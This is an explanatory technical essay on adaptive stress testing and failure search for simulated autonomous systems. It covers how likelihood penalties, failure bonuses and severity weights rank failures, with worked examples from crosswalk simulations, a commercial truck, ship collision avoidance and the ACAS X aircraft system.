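# Plausibility and severity in the search for failures of simulated AI systems

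## What a failure search does and why it needs a limit

A failure search tests an AI system in simulation. An algorithm controls the simulated surroundings, such as the wind, other drivers or sensor noise, and looks for conditions under which the system fails. Engineers use it on aircraft collision-avoidance software, self-driving cars and ships, where real-world trials are slow and can kill people. Testers of language models have adopted the same idea, with the algorithm controlling a simulated user.

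Failure search fills a gap between two older methods. Formal verification tries to prove that a system cannot fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) points out that it often cannot handle large systems, because it has to consider every possible execution. Ordinary simulation under random conditions can handle large systems, but a mature system may run for a very long time without failing. A failure search finds failures sooner by steering the simulation towards them. Without a limit, however, it finds failures that could hardly happen. Testers therefore penalize the search for using unlikely conditions, but this penalty can make it miss accidents that are rare but terrible.

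### The parts of a simulated test

In a simulation, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk as a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. The car's driving software is the *system under test*. The *environment* is everything else in the simulation, including the road, the pedestrian, and whatever corrupts the sensor readings before they reach the software.

The simulation moves forward in short steps. At each step, the software receives an observation and chooses an action, such as braking, while the search chooses a *disturbance*. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses this term for any random variable that can influence the environment, from wind strength to the movements of other vehicles. Here, the disturbance might be a slight change in the pedestrian's pace together with a thirty-centimetre error in the position the sensors report for her. The whole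 sequence of states and disturbances in one run is called a *trajectory*.

The tester also has to define a *failure event*. This is easy for the crosswalk, where a failure is the car touching the pedestrian. Because this definition involves both the car and the pedestrian, Corso and colleagues insist that testers examine the system and its environment together. Software that looks faultless on its own may still fail when a pedestrian hesitates in the middle of the road.

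The last part is the *disturbance model*, a probability distribution that gives how likely each disturbance is in normal operation. For example, a small change of pace is more likely than a sudden sprint. Testers base the model on expert knowledge or fit it to data, and it need not match the real world accurately. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial truck by adding errors to the position at which it perceived a nearby vehicle. They assumed the size of these errors rather than measuring a real sensor. Along the road, the errors had a standard deviation of one metre plus two centimetres for every metre of distance, so two metres at a distance of fifty. They treated this as the worst that a sensor within its specification would do, so "likely" in their results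 means likely for a sensor that only just meets its specification.

### How an algorithm looks for failures

The simplest procedure, *Monte Carlo sampling*, is to draw every disturbance at random from the disturbance model, run the simulation, and count the failures. Each kind of failure then turns up about as often as the model implies. The problem is that failures are rare. *Policy Validation*, a chapter of the 2022 textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, gives an example from aircraft collision avoidance in which 10,000 simulated encounters contained three collisions. That was too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a collision ran from slightly below zero to about 6 in 10,000. Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 random simulations of their truck, which took more than 26 hours and produced no collisions.

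Trying every possible trajectory is also infeasible. With only ten disturbances to choose from at each of fifty steps, there would be 10^50 trajectories. A search algorithm therefore needs some sign that it is getting closer to a failure. This is usually the *miss distance*, a measure of how close a run came to failure. For the crosswalk, it could be the smallest gap between the bumper and the pedestrian. Without such a measure, the algorithm has no way to rank a run in which the car stops just short of her above one in which she never leaves the kerb.

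*Monte Carlo tree search* uses such hints to build a branching record of the choices it has tried. If runs in which the pedestrian sets off early have tended to end in close calls, the algorithm follows that branch, adds a new disturbance (she slows down, say), and lets the rest of the run play out at random. It then credits the outcome to every choice along the branch, so that it tries promising beginnings more often. It also gives a bonus to choices it has seldom tried, which keeps it from settling on the first branch that looked good.

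Corso and colleagues class tree search as a form of *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in some surroundings, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run. The technique can be used to train the car, but here the agent controls the pedestrian and the sensor noise, and the car's software is part of the surroundings. Because the agent maximises the total reward rather than the next one, it can learn to make an early move that looks harmless but leads to a collision several seconds later.

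In its more common form, reinforcement learning produces a *policy*, a rule that picks the next disturbance from the current situation. A policy can also work in scenarios other than the one it was trained on. Warner and colleagues trained one on a manoeuvre in which another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and it caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. When they shifted the cut-in distance by five metres in either direction, all 100 runs of each new version ended in a collision. According to Corso and colleagues, however, training can need many simulations and is sometimes brittle.

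### Why an unrestricted search tells a tester little

Nothing in this setup restricts the search to sensible failures. If the agent is rewarded for collisions, it will produce them in the easiest way it can, and there is nearly always an easy way. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, leaving no time to react.

The same problem arises at the crosswalk. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. A search that can move the pedestrian without limit will make her leap off the kerb five metres in front of the car. The car will hit her, but the tester will learn only that a car at that speed cannot stop within five metres.

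Such a result does not help to distinguish excellent driving software from poor software, because the search would have found the same collision with either. It also makes more useful findings less likely. An agent that already earns its reward from the leap is unlikely to look for a failure that an engineer could repair, such as one where a pedestrian hesitates halfway across and this particular software misreads the hesitation.

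So the search needs a limit on what it may do to the environment, or at least a penalty for doing strange things. Where a disturbance model exists, the penalty can depend on likelihood. Lee and colleagues' method, *adaptive stress testing*, uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely trajectory ending in failure, with a reward that falls as the disturbances become less likely. Without a trustworthy disturbance model, testers can use rules about behaviour instead. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), the search steers other ships towards a vessel with collision-avoidance software, and the reward discourages abrupt course changes by those ships. Corso and colleagues describe a similar approach for road traffic, which penalises simulated drivers for breaking constraints such as traffic laws.

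A limit on strangeness does not settle whether the software was at fault, though. Warner and colleagues ran a second search on their truck, which starts from the disturbance model and aims at a diverse set of failures, and it found nine collisions in 300 runs. They classed five as failures of the planning software and four as unavoidable, because avoiding the crash would have required harder braking than the truck could manage. That division is not firm, because the required braking passed the truck's limit on average only 0.23 seconds before impact, and a truck that could no longer stop at that point might have avoided the crash if its software had behaved differently two seconds earlier.

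### Three questions a tester can ask

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, and Sitorus and colleagues still use the same list five years later. Here, *x* is a trajectory of disturbances, *p(x)* is its likelihood under the disturbance model, and *x* is a failure if the run it produces violates the safety requirement.

*Falsification* means finding any *x* that is a failure. Finding one shows that the system can fail and one way in which it does, which is valuable while engineers are still learning how their system behaves. The task places no condition on *p(x)*, so the pedestrian who leaps in front of the bumper counts as a valid result. A search that finds no failure proves little. In a plain-language account of the survey, Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how sure anyone can be that the system is safe after such a search.

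*Most likely failure analysis* means finding the failure with the largest *p(x)*, which shows how ordinary the circumstances can be in which the system still fails. *Policy Validation* describes how to use the result. The tester plays the trajectory back and judges whether it merits concern. If even the most likely failure is very implausible, the tester can be more confident in the system. If it looks like something that could happen in ordinary conditions, the designers can give the system stronger manoeuvres, change what it optimises for, or decline to deploy it. An implausible result is reassuring only if the search really found the most likely failure, because an algorithm can get stuck on an odd failure and miss a more likely one.

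*Failure probability estimation* predicts how often the system will fail, counting all failures, each weighted by its likelihood. Regulators and buyers need this number for acceptance and certification. Estimating it requires many failures, whereas the other two tasks can end after finding one.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose the car can fail along 501 trajectories, one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the others with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each. Falsification may return any of the 501. The most likely failure is the first, which is ten times as likely as any other. But the total probability of failure is 51 in 10,000, and the first trajectory accounts for about 2% of it, so repairing that one alone would leave the car almost as likely to fail as before.

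### Plausibility and severity

*Plausibility* is how readily a trajectory could occur in real use. Possible proxies for it include likelihood under a disturbance model, a rule of behaviour and a judge's rating. *Severity* is how bad the failure is, on a scale the tester must choose. Because plausibility describes how a run reaches its failure and severity describes the failure itself, failures at the crosswalk can have any combination of the two.

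| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | The pedestrian slows a little halfway across. The car brakes slightly late and brushes her bag at walking pace. | She crosses at a steady, ordinary pace. The software predicts that she will wait at the kerb, and the car hits her without braking. |
| **Unlikely** | She stops, runs back, then turns round again. The car has almost come to a standstill and nudges her. | For two full seconds the sensors place her three metres from her true position. The car accelerates through the crosswalk and hits her. |

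Every tester wants to find likely, severe failures first, and unlikely, mild ones can wait. Testers must choose how to rank failures that are likely but mild against those that are unlikely but severe, because a search that ranks by likelihood alone will report the brushed bag ahead of the accelerating car, however large the difference in harm.

None of the three tasks includes severity. The requirement either holds or it does not, and a brushed bag violates it just as a fatal impact does. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish degrees of failure and that, once it has found a failure, it uses the rest of the search only to make the trajectory more likely. The omission is a little odd by the standards of reliability engineering. Sitorus and colleagues, summarising that field, write that analysts trace the effects of a failure mainly to separate severe failures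 from less severe ones, yet their restatement of the three tasks has no term for severity.

When a severe failure takes a larger error than a mild one, the most likely failure will tend to be one of the milder ones. Warner and colleagues measured severity for the truck as the square of its speed relative to the other vehicle at impact, and found that severe collisions were less likely than minor ones. The two searches they compared show the same pattern. Reinforcement learning found collisions with an average severity of about 165, even though its reward favoured likely disturbances. The search for a diverse set of failures found much likelier collisions, with an average severity of about 115. The second average rests on only nine collisions, and both come from a single highway manoeuvre, so the size of the gap means little. The direction is what one would expect, since it usually takes a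 larger error in perception to keep a truck from braking at all than to make it brake late.

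## How a likelihood penalty ranks failures

Adaptive stress testing gives each simulated run a single score, and the search returns the run with the highest. To make that run the most likely failure, the score includes a bonus for failure, which places every failing run above every safe one, and a penalty for unlikely disturbances, which orders the failing runs by likelihood.

### The reward, step by step

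Lee and colleagues build the score from rewards that the search agent collects during the run:

- log p(x | s) at every step before the last, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of the chosen disturbance x in the current state s
- R_E at the end, if the run ends in the failure event, where R_E is a constant of zero or more
- −d at the end, if the run ends safely, where d is the miss distance

The log p(x | s) term is the *likelihood penalty*. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the agent receives a larger penalty for an unlikely disturbance than for an ordinary one. In natural logarithms, which all the figures below use, the penalty is 0.11 for a disturbance with a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 for one with a probability of 0.01.

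Suppose that the pedestrian at the crosswalk keeps her pace at each step with probability 0.9, slows with probability 0.09 and stops with probability 0.01, and that a run lasts three steps. In one run she slows once and otherwise keeps her pace, and the car hits her. That run has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.0729, and its penalties add up to 2.62. In another run she stops, walks on and then slows, and the car also hits her. That run has a likelihood of 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.00081, and its penalties add up to 7.12. Both runs have the same R_E, so the first scores 4.5 higher.

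The penalty uses a logarithm because reinforcement learning adds rewards, whereas the probabilities of independent disturbances multiply. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, the sum of the logs is the log of the product. A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the failing run with the largest sum also has the largest product and is the most likely failure.

This works only if every step counts equally. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a fixed factor per step, but Lee and colleagues set that factor to 1, so later rewards count in full. With a factor of 0.95, the penalty for a disturbance fifty steps into the run would be less than a tenth of the penalty for the same disturbance at the start, and the agent would learn to save its least likely disturbances for late in the run.

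### How large the failure bonus has to be

Suppose that engineers improve the driving software so that it copes with the simple hesitation, and only the run in which the pedestrian stops, walks on and slows still ends in a collision. That run scores R_E − 7.12. If she keeps her pace throughout, the car stops two metres short of her, and the run scores −0.32 − 2 = −2.32. With R_E at zero, which the definition allows, the safe run wins. The search would then return a run without a failure even if it had come across the collision on the way. Here R_E has to be above 4.8. In general, a failing run outranks a safe one only if

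R_E + d > log p(safe run) − log p(failing run)

The rarer the failure, the larger this gap must be. Near misses are the hardest to outrank because their *d* is close to zero. If the bonus is too small, rare failures are the first to fall below them in the ranking.

Lee and colleagues say that the difference between the bonus and the miss penalty must be sufficiently large. However, the last line of their derivation replaces the sum of logs with the product of likelihoods, leaves R_E and *d* unchanged, and presents the two expressions as equivalent, which they are not for the numbers above. With the product, the collision scores 0.00081 + R_E and the safe run scores 0.729 − 2 = −1.27, so the collision scores higher even when R_E is zero. Under the actual reward, the safe run scores higher in that case. The paper justifies the replacement by the convexity of the logarithm, but the logarithm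 is concave. The replacement is valid among failing runs because the logarithm always increases and these runs all carry the same R_E. So the method finds the most likely failure, provided that the difference between the bonus and the penalty is large enough and the search is good enough.

Other versions of the reward set the gap differently. *Policy Validation* gives failing runs a final reward of zero and safe runs one of minus infinity, which guarantees the right order. But this makes all safe runs equally bad, so the reward doesn't guide the search toward near misses. The chapter advises replacing the infinite penalty with a softer one, for instance one based on the miss distance. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) also give failures zero, but they penalize safe runs by a large constant α plus a multiple of the miss distance. This is equivalent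 to subtracting R_E from every final reward in Lee and colleagues' scheme, so α corresponds to the bonus R_E. Koren and colleagues suggest an α of 10,000 for a cart that balances a pole and 100,000 for a car at a crosswalk.

Those values are larger than necessary. In Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, the failing runs of a taxiing aeroplane have log-likelihoods between −98 and −253, so a gap of a few hundred would have been enough. An overly large gap doesn't affect the ranking, but it may make learning harder, because the agent has to learn from differences of a few points in log-likelihood beside a penalty of 100,000.

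Sitorus and colleagues use no such constant in their tests of ship collision avoidance. A collision scores zero, and a run that ends safely loses *C* × log(1 + *D*), where *D* is how far outside the collision threshold the other ship finished and *C* is a scaling coefficient. If the ship finished one metre outside, the loss is only 0.69 × *C*. Unless *C* is large, a smooth near miss can outscore a collision that needed an abrupt turn.

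Stanford AI Lab describes the same problem in terms of a cost that the search minimises. Ideally, the cost of a safe trajectory *X* is c(X), such as its miss distance, and the cost of a failing one is −p(X). A miss distance cannot be negative, so every failure ranks ahead of every safe run without any bonus. In practice, the post says, a penalised cost may be easier to optimise:

c′(X) = c(X) − λ p(X)

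Here λ is the penalty weight. It is awkward to set because the formula uses the probability itself rather than its logarithm. With λ at 1 and distances in metres, a one-in-ten-thousand trajectory and a one-in-ten-million trajectory differ in score by only as much as a tenth of a millimetre of miss distance. Raising λ to 10,000 makes likelihood matter, but a collision with a probability of 1 in 10,000 then scores −1, while a run that misses by fifty metres with a probability of 1 in 100 scores 50 − 100 = −50. The search ranks the miss ahead of the collision because its score is lower. With logarithms and λ at 1, a thousandfold difference in probability changes the score by 6.9 points, however small the probabilities are.

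### Bringing severity into the score

None of these rewards grades failures by severity. Let S(x) be the severity of a failing trajectory *x*, and p(x) its probability. A tester who wants both to count could have the search maximise any of these:

- a weighted sum, ln S(x) + λ ln p(x)
- severity above a likelihood floor, that is S(x) among failures with p(x) of at least some chosen minimum
- expected harm, S(x) × p(x)

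Maximising the weighted sum log S(x) + λ log p(x) is the same as maximising S(x) × p(x)^λ, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. With λ at 1, this product is expected harm. With λ at 2, the search treats a one-in-ten-thousand failure as if it were one in a hundred million. With λ at zero, it ignores probability, and as λ grows, the ranking approaches that of adaptive stress testing.

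Take three failures, with severity on a scale where the mildest counts as 1.

| Failure | Probability | Severity | ln severity | ln probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^-4 | 1 | 0 | −9.21 | 0.0001 |
| B | 10^-7 | 5,000 | 8.52 | −16.12 | 0.0005 |
| C | 10^-6 | 20 | 3.00 | −13.82 | 0.00002 |

Adaptive stress testing returns A because it is the most likely failure. Ranking by expected harm selects B, which is a thousand times less likely than A but five thousand times as severe. The weighted sum scores the two equally when ln 5,000 = λ × ln 1,000, or 8.52 = λ × 6.91, which gives a λ of about 1.23. It returns B when λ is below that value and A when λ is above it.

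A small increase in λ, from 1 to 1.3, changes the top-ranked failure from failure B, a catastrophe, to a scrape. The ranking is also sensitive to the severity scale. At a λ of 1, failure B ranks first only while its severity is above 1,000, and few testers could justify scoring it 5,000 rather than 900.

C beats A only if λ is below 0.65 and beats B only if λ is above 2.40, so no value of λ selects C. It is still reasonable to want to know about C, which is twenty times as severe as A and ten times as likely as B. *Policy Validation* calls a policy *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it on the measures that matter, and C is Pareto optimal among the three failures in the same sense. A weighted sum can miss such a failure because it finds only the points that a straight line can touch from outside on a chart of log severity against log probability, and C lies below the line from A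 to B. C's severity would have to exceed about 292 before any λ could select it.

A floor of 10^-6 does return C, because B falls below the floor and C is worse than A. As the floor drops from 10^-4 to 10^-7, the search returns A, then C, then B, so a tester who searches at several floors finds all three. The drawback is that the cutoff is abrupt. A floor of 10^-6 excludes a failure with a probability of 0.9 in a million however many people it would kill, and a small error in the disturbance model can move a failure across the cutoff.

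*Policy Validation* treats the weighted sum and the floor as closely related. Its adversary maximises −R + λ log T, where R is the reward that the designers gave the system and T is the probability of each transition. The chapter describes the result as the trajectory that minimises the system's reward "given some level of probability". This is correct in that any outcome the weighted sum returns is the worst at its own level of probability or above. But the weighted sum cannot always return the worst outcome above a given floor. C is the worst outcome at 10^-6 or above, and no weight returns it.

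The chapter's formula also uses severity itself rather than its logarithm. Applied to the table, that moves the switch between A and B from λ = 1.23 to about 724, so λ values from different studies are comparable only if the studies measure severity in the same way. And because R is the designers' own reward, the test reflects their priorities. In the chapter's aircraft example, the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for each change of instruction to the pilot, so an adversary using that reward would treat a hundred changes of instruction as being as bad as a collision. Anyone who includes severity in the reward, as in the tests of a flight management system described below, has to choose a scale of harm first.

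Expected harm is arguably what a safety engineer cares about most, but the relevant quantity is the total over all failures, which *Policy Validation* writes as a sum of harm times probability over every trajectory. A search for the largest single term in that sum can point to the wrong problem. If the system can fail in a thousand slight variations of C, each with a probability of one in a million, together they contribute 0.02, forty times as much as B, but the search would still rank B first. Similarly, Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure found by adaptive stress testing is useful partly because it bounds the likelihood of all the others. It bounds the likelihood of each one but not their total, as in the earlier example of 501 failing trajectories. This is a reason to sample from the whole failure distribution instead.

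### One large shock or ten small nudges

In most simulators the disturbances are continuous quantities, such as an error in a measured position, and testers commonly model them with a *Gaussian* distribution (the bell curve). Its density is proportional to e^(−z²/2), where *z* is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, or sigmas. The log penalty for a disturbance is therefore z²/2 plus a constant.

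Suppose the position sensor at the crosswalk has a standard deviation of ten centimetres, and two ten-step runs both end in a collision. In the first run, the sensor is off by sixty centimetres for one step and exact for the other nine. This single 6-sigma error has a penalty of 18. In the second run, the sensor is off by twenty centimetres at every step. Each of these ten 2-sigma errors has a penalty of 2, for a total of 20, so the search reports the first run as the likelier failure.

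Many engineers would consider the constant offset more likely than the single large shock. A sensor with Gaussian noise produces an error of six sigmas or more about once in 500 million readings, whereas a sensor mounted slightly askew would produce a constant offset of twenty centimetres. The penalty counts the offset ten times because Lee and colleagues, like Julian and colleagues, assume that the disturbances at different steps are independent. If all ten errors have the same cause, the model overstates how unlikely they are. Its estimate for the shock may also be badly wrong, since hardly anyone has enough data to know how often a sensor errs by six sigmas.

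The shock run ranks ahead of the nudges only because its sensor has no error in the other nine steps. An ordinary Gaussian reading has an average penalty of 0.5, so nine of them would add 4.5 and bring the shock run's penalty to 22.5, higher than that of the nudges. Searches for the highest likelihood generally produce such error-free steps, because the most likely value of every disturbance is its mean. The search therefore uses the mean wherever the failure doesn't require another value, although a real sensor would almost never give such a run of readings.

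Squaring favours many small errors over a single shock when the errors accumulate, as when a series of pushes drives a vehicle off course. Ten nudges of 0.6 sigma add up to the same six sigmas as the shock, but their total penalty is only 1.8. The search selects a shock when the software tolerates small errors and a disturbance must exceed some threshold to cause a failure.

A different penalty changes these comparisons. In their crosswalk example, Koren and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which for a single variable is *z*, unsquared. One 5-sigma disturbance then has a penalty of 5, less than the total of 6 for two 3-sigma disturbances. The log-likelihood reverses the order, with penalties of 12.5 and 9. A search that adds up unsquared distances therefore does not optimize for the most likely failure under a Gaussian model, although it still discourages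 extreme disturbances. The paper's general formula also subtracts a term that the text recommends making proportional to the log-probability, and implementing this literally would reward unlikely disturbances.

### Longer runs and the units of a density

The constant left out above affects the ranking only when runs differ in length. With disturbances measured in *z*, it adds 0.92 to the penalty at every step, even when the disturbance is exactly at its mean. In a simulator that takes ten steps a second, a ten-second run in which nothing unusual happens has a penalty of 92, while a five-second run with one 6-sigma shock has a penalty of 46 + 18 = 64. If both runs end in a collision, the search will report the one with the shock, although an engineer would worry far more about the collision that needed no disturbance.

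Julian and colleagues, for example, tested a neural network that steers a simulated Cessna along a taxiway using one camera image per second, reduced to 128 grey pixels. Each second, the search set a limit on how much any pixel's brightness could change, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a verification tool found the changes within that limit that would affect the steering most. A Gaussian centred on zero gave the likelihood of each limit, and the published scores are consistent with a standard deviation of 0.01. A run counted as a failure if the aeroplane strayed more than ten metres from the centreline.

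With pixel changes of 0.040, the aeroplane left the taxiway after 11 images, with a log-likelihood of −98.1. With smaller changes of 0.028, it took 26 images, and the log-likelihood was −125.8. Each image lowered the log-likelihood by an average of 4.8 in the longer run and 8.9 in the shorter one. The longer run's steps were therefore more likely on average, but it ranks lower because it has more than twice as many of them. Julian and colleagues report the same effect in their other searches, where longer sequences had a lower log-likelihood even though the average disturbance was smaller.

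Averaging the penalty over the steps creates a new problem, because an agent can dilute the penalty for a 6-sigma shock by surrounding it with hundreds of steps that have only small disturbances.

Those scores also make the failures look more likely than they are, because the Gaussian accounts only for the size of the pixel changes, not for how improbable the worst possible pattern is. When Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 random patterns for each image and kept the most effective, with changes of up to 0.035, the aeroplane never strayed more than five metres. At the same limit, the verification tool's patterns pushed it off the taxiway.

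The same experiments show that a search can fall far short of the highest reward available to it. When the search could only choose between the strongest change in one direction and the strongest in the other, at a limit of 0.035, it found a failure with a log-likelihood of −147.9. When it also had four gentler options, it returned a less likely failure, with a log-likelihood of −249.5, even though the better sequence was still available.

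Run length is troublesome because, for a continuous disturbance, p(x | s) is a density, which gives probability per unit of measurement and must be multiplied by a width to give a probability. For the crosswalk sensor, the density at zero error is 3.99 per metre, or 0.0399 per centimetre. Either way, the chance of an error within half a centimetre of zero is about 4%. But the reward uses the logarithm of the density alone, which is +1.38 in metres and −3.22 in centimetres. An agent therefore has a reason to prolong the run if its simulator works in metres, because each quiet step earns a small reward, but to end it quickly if the simulator works in centimetres, because every step is penalised.

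Changing units shifts the log-likelihood by the same amount at each step, so it can change the order of runs of different lengths but not of runs of equal length. The published scores for the Cessna correspond to measuring pixel changes in standard deviations. With the same images and flight paths, but with pixel changes measured on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, the 11-image failure would score −47.5 and the 26-image failure −6.1, so the longer, gentler run would come first. On the 0-to-255 scale that image files commonly use, the scores would be −108.4 and −150.2, and the short, harsh run would come first again.

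Sitorus and colleagues avoid the problem of units by rescaling. They take the log-density of each change of course, subtract the log-density of no change, and divide by the difference in log-density between no change and the largest change allowed. No change then scores 0 and the largest scores −1, whatever the units. For a Gaussian centred on zero, however, the standard deviation also cancels, so the score is minus the square of the ratio of the change to the largest change allowed. A fleet that turns sharply every hour and a fleet that almost never does would get the same penalty for the same turn. The penalty is a sensible way to discourage jerky steering, but it no longer reflects how often ships steer that way.

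Lee and colleagues report densities for the aircraft encounters they found and describe such a figure as an "unnormalized measure of likelihood of occurrence". The highest is 2.7 × 10^-4, which does not mean odds of one in 3,700, and they judge the encounter operationally very rare. Confusing a density with a probability matters most when setting a likelihood floor. A floor of 10^-6 on a probability sets a level of risk that people can debate, but the same floor on a density lets different failures through depending on whether the simulator works in feet or metres.

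## Aircraft collision avoidance: the most likely near miss

Those densities come from tests of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to replace the older TCAS. Large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry such a system, which monitors nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. TCAS entered service in 1993, and by 2007 collisions had become so rare that Kuchar and Drumm expected one for every 100 million hours of jet transport flight (*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, 2007).

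No aircraft collision avoidance system can prevent every collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) attribute this to noisy surveillance data, the time pilots take to respond, and the need to keep the number of alerts acceptable. The developers wanted to know how the remaining failures happen, so Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to an early prototype.

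### The simulated encounter

The failure event is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A run ends as soon as this happens, so the search treats a pass at 400 feet and a direct hit as the same failure.

Each run in the main study starts with two aircraft, both carrying ACAS X, on courses likely to bring them close together. The starting positions, speeds and headings come from an encounter model that Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) prepared for the FAA and described in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*. One part of the model describes the geometry of two aircraft at their closest point, and the other describes how pilots' commands change over time. Both are based on a large amount of radar data from across US airspace.

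The simulation advances one second at a time for at most 50 seconds. The disturbances are the pilots' commands for changes in airspeed, rates of climb or descent, and rates of turn. When ACAS X first issues an instruction, called an *advisory*, the simulated pilot carries on as before for five seconds and then complies fully. The delay is three seconds for any later advisory. Once the pilot responds, the advisory determines the vertical motion, but the encounter model still supplies the turns and speed changes. Everything else is fixed and the sensors have no noise, so the search can cause a failure only through the way the pilots fly.

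### Searching over random seeds

The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software. The testers could start it and advance it one second at a time, but they could not read or set its internal state. This complicates tree search, which has to return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

Lee and colleagues solved the problem with *seeds*, which initialise a random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same random draws. The search picks a seed for each second instead of choosing the pilots' commands directly, and the simulator uses that seed to draw the commands from the encounter model. To go back to the twelfth second, the search restarts the encounter, replays the first twelve seeds and then tries a new thirteenth. The simulator has to report only the likelihood of each draw, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance, which here is the smallest distance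 between the aircraft.

The drawback is that the command can't be predicted from the seed. Two neighbouring seeds may produce a gentle left turn and a steep descent. If a turn looks promising, the search can't make it slightly tighter and has to draw another seed.

Drawing commands from the encounter model also limits strange behaviour before the likelihood penalty applies, because very unlikely commands are rarely drawn. With Lee and colleagues' settings, a search of 2,000 runs tries about 320 seeds for the first second of an encounter. Those seeds will almost never produce a one-in-a-million command, so the search is likely to miss a failure that depends on one. *AdaStress*, a later open-source package for the method, also supports simulators in which the search samples the random variables directly.

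### Near misses between two aircraft

Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting states from the encounter model and ran 2,000 simulations from each. The search found a near mid-air collision for 18 of the starting states.

The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search makes 2,000 guided attempts at each encounter and only one has to produce a failure. In nearly six million simulated encounters from the same model, a later prototype of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, roughly a thousandth of that figure.

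Lee and colleagues ran the tree search and random (Monte Carlo) sampling on a laptop for the same computing time, up to about 40 minutes per encounter. The tree search found more failures as the time increased, while random sampling found none.

The testers sorted the failures by hand and found that most had several causes. In the crossing encounter, which has a density of 5.3 × 10^-18, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to the first aircraft. During the pilot's five-second delay, the aircraft crossed in altitude, so the first aircraft began its climb from below the second. ACAS X later reversed the advisory, but the pilot's delay left too little time to respond, and the near mid-air collision occurred at 36 seconds. The aircraft had also been turning towards each other, which shortened the time to respond.

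Another encounter had a similar crossing, but one aircraft was turning at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast. The failure came at 48 seconds. The encounter's probability density is 6.5 × 10^-17, and Lee and colleagues call the combination operationally very unlikely.

In other failures, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. ACAS X could guard against this by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more alerts in encounters that would have ended safely. A designer has to know how often pilots make such manoeuvres to decide whether earlier intervention is worth the extra alerts.

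### A failure that needs three aircraft

For encounters with three aircraft, the testers spaced the aircraft equally around a circle, all heading for the centre and due to meet there after about 40 seconds. They drew the speeds, altitudes and vertical rates from uniform distributions and ran 1,000 simulations from each of 100 starting states. The search found 25 near mid-air collisions. Since the aircraft converge by design, this figure does not measure how often three aircraft nearly collide in real airspace.

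Some of these encounters may have had no good solution. In one, an aircraft had to avoid a second aircraft below it while a third closed in from above. Lee and colleagues conceded in 2015 that this was a somewhat unfair test.

Other failures exposed a weakness in the design. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, exchanging messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In these failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and ACAS X gave them all the same vertical rate to follow. They complied and met without gaining any vertical separation.

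The developers already knew about this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it. The search still found a real fault without guidance on where to look. Testers hope to find this kind of failure, because the pilots obeyed and the instructions themselves brought the aircraft together.

### Where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not

When a new system replaces an old one, its owners also want to know whether it has introduced failures that the old one avoids. *Differential stress testing* searches for these failures. Lee and colleagues ran two copies of the simulator, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS, using the same seeds so that the pilots behaved identically until the two systems gave different advice.

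The search receives a bonus if the run with ACAS X contains a near mid-air collision and an equal penalty if the run with TCAS does. The reward also includes the log-likelihoods of both runs. The testers searched 2,700 starting states, with 3,000 iterations each, and kept the ten best trajectories from every search. Only 28 of these 27,000 trajectories contained a near mid-air collision with ACAS X, and they came from ten starting states. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports that each search took three hours on one processor, or about 8,100 processor-hours in total.

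The testers then swapped the systems and found 39 failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoids, from 22 starting states. Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that this agrees with earlier random simulations, in which ACAS X was also safer. The agreement is weak evidence, because the counts depend on which failures the search happened to reach, and several failures share a starting state. The six million random encounters are a better basis for comparison. In those, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 20% lower with ACAS X.

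The individual failures are more informative than the counts. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one ACAS X failure, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS resolved the same encounter by instructing both pilots earlier. TCAS had trouble when it reversed its advice. In one failure, it did so shortly before the aircraft crossed in altitude, which brought them back together. ACAS X kept the aircraft apart from the start in that encounter.

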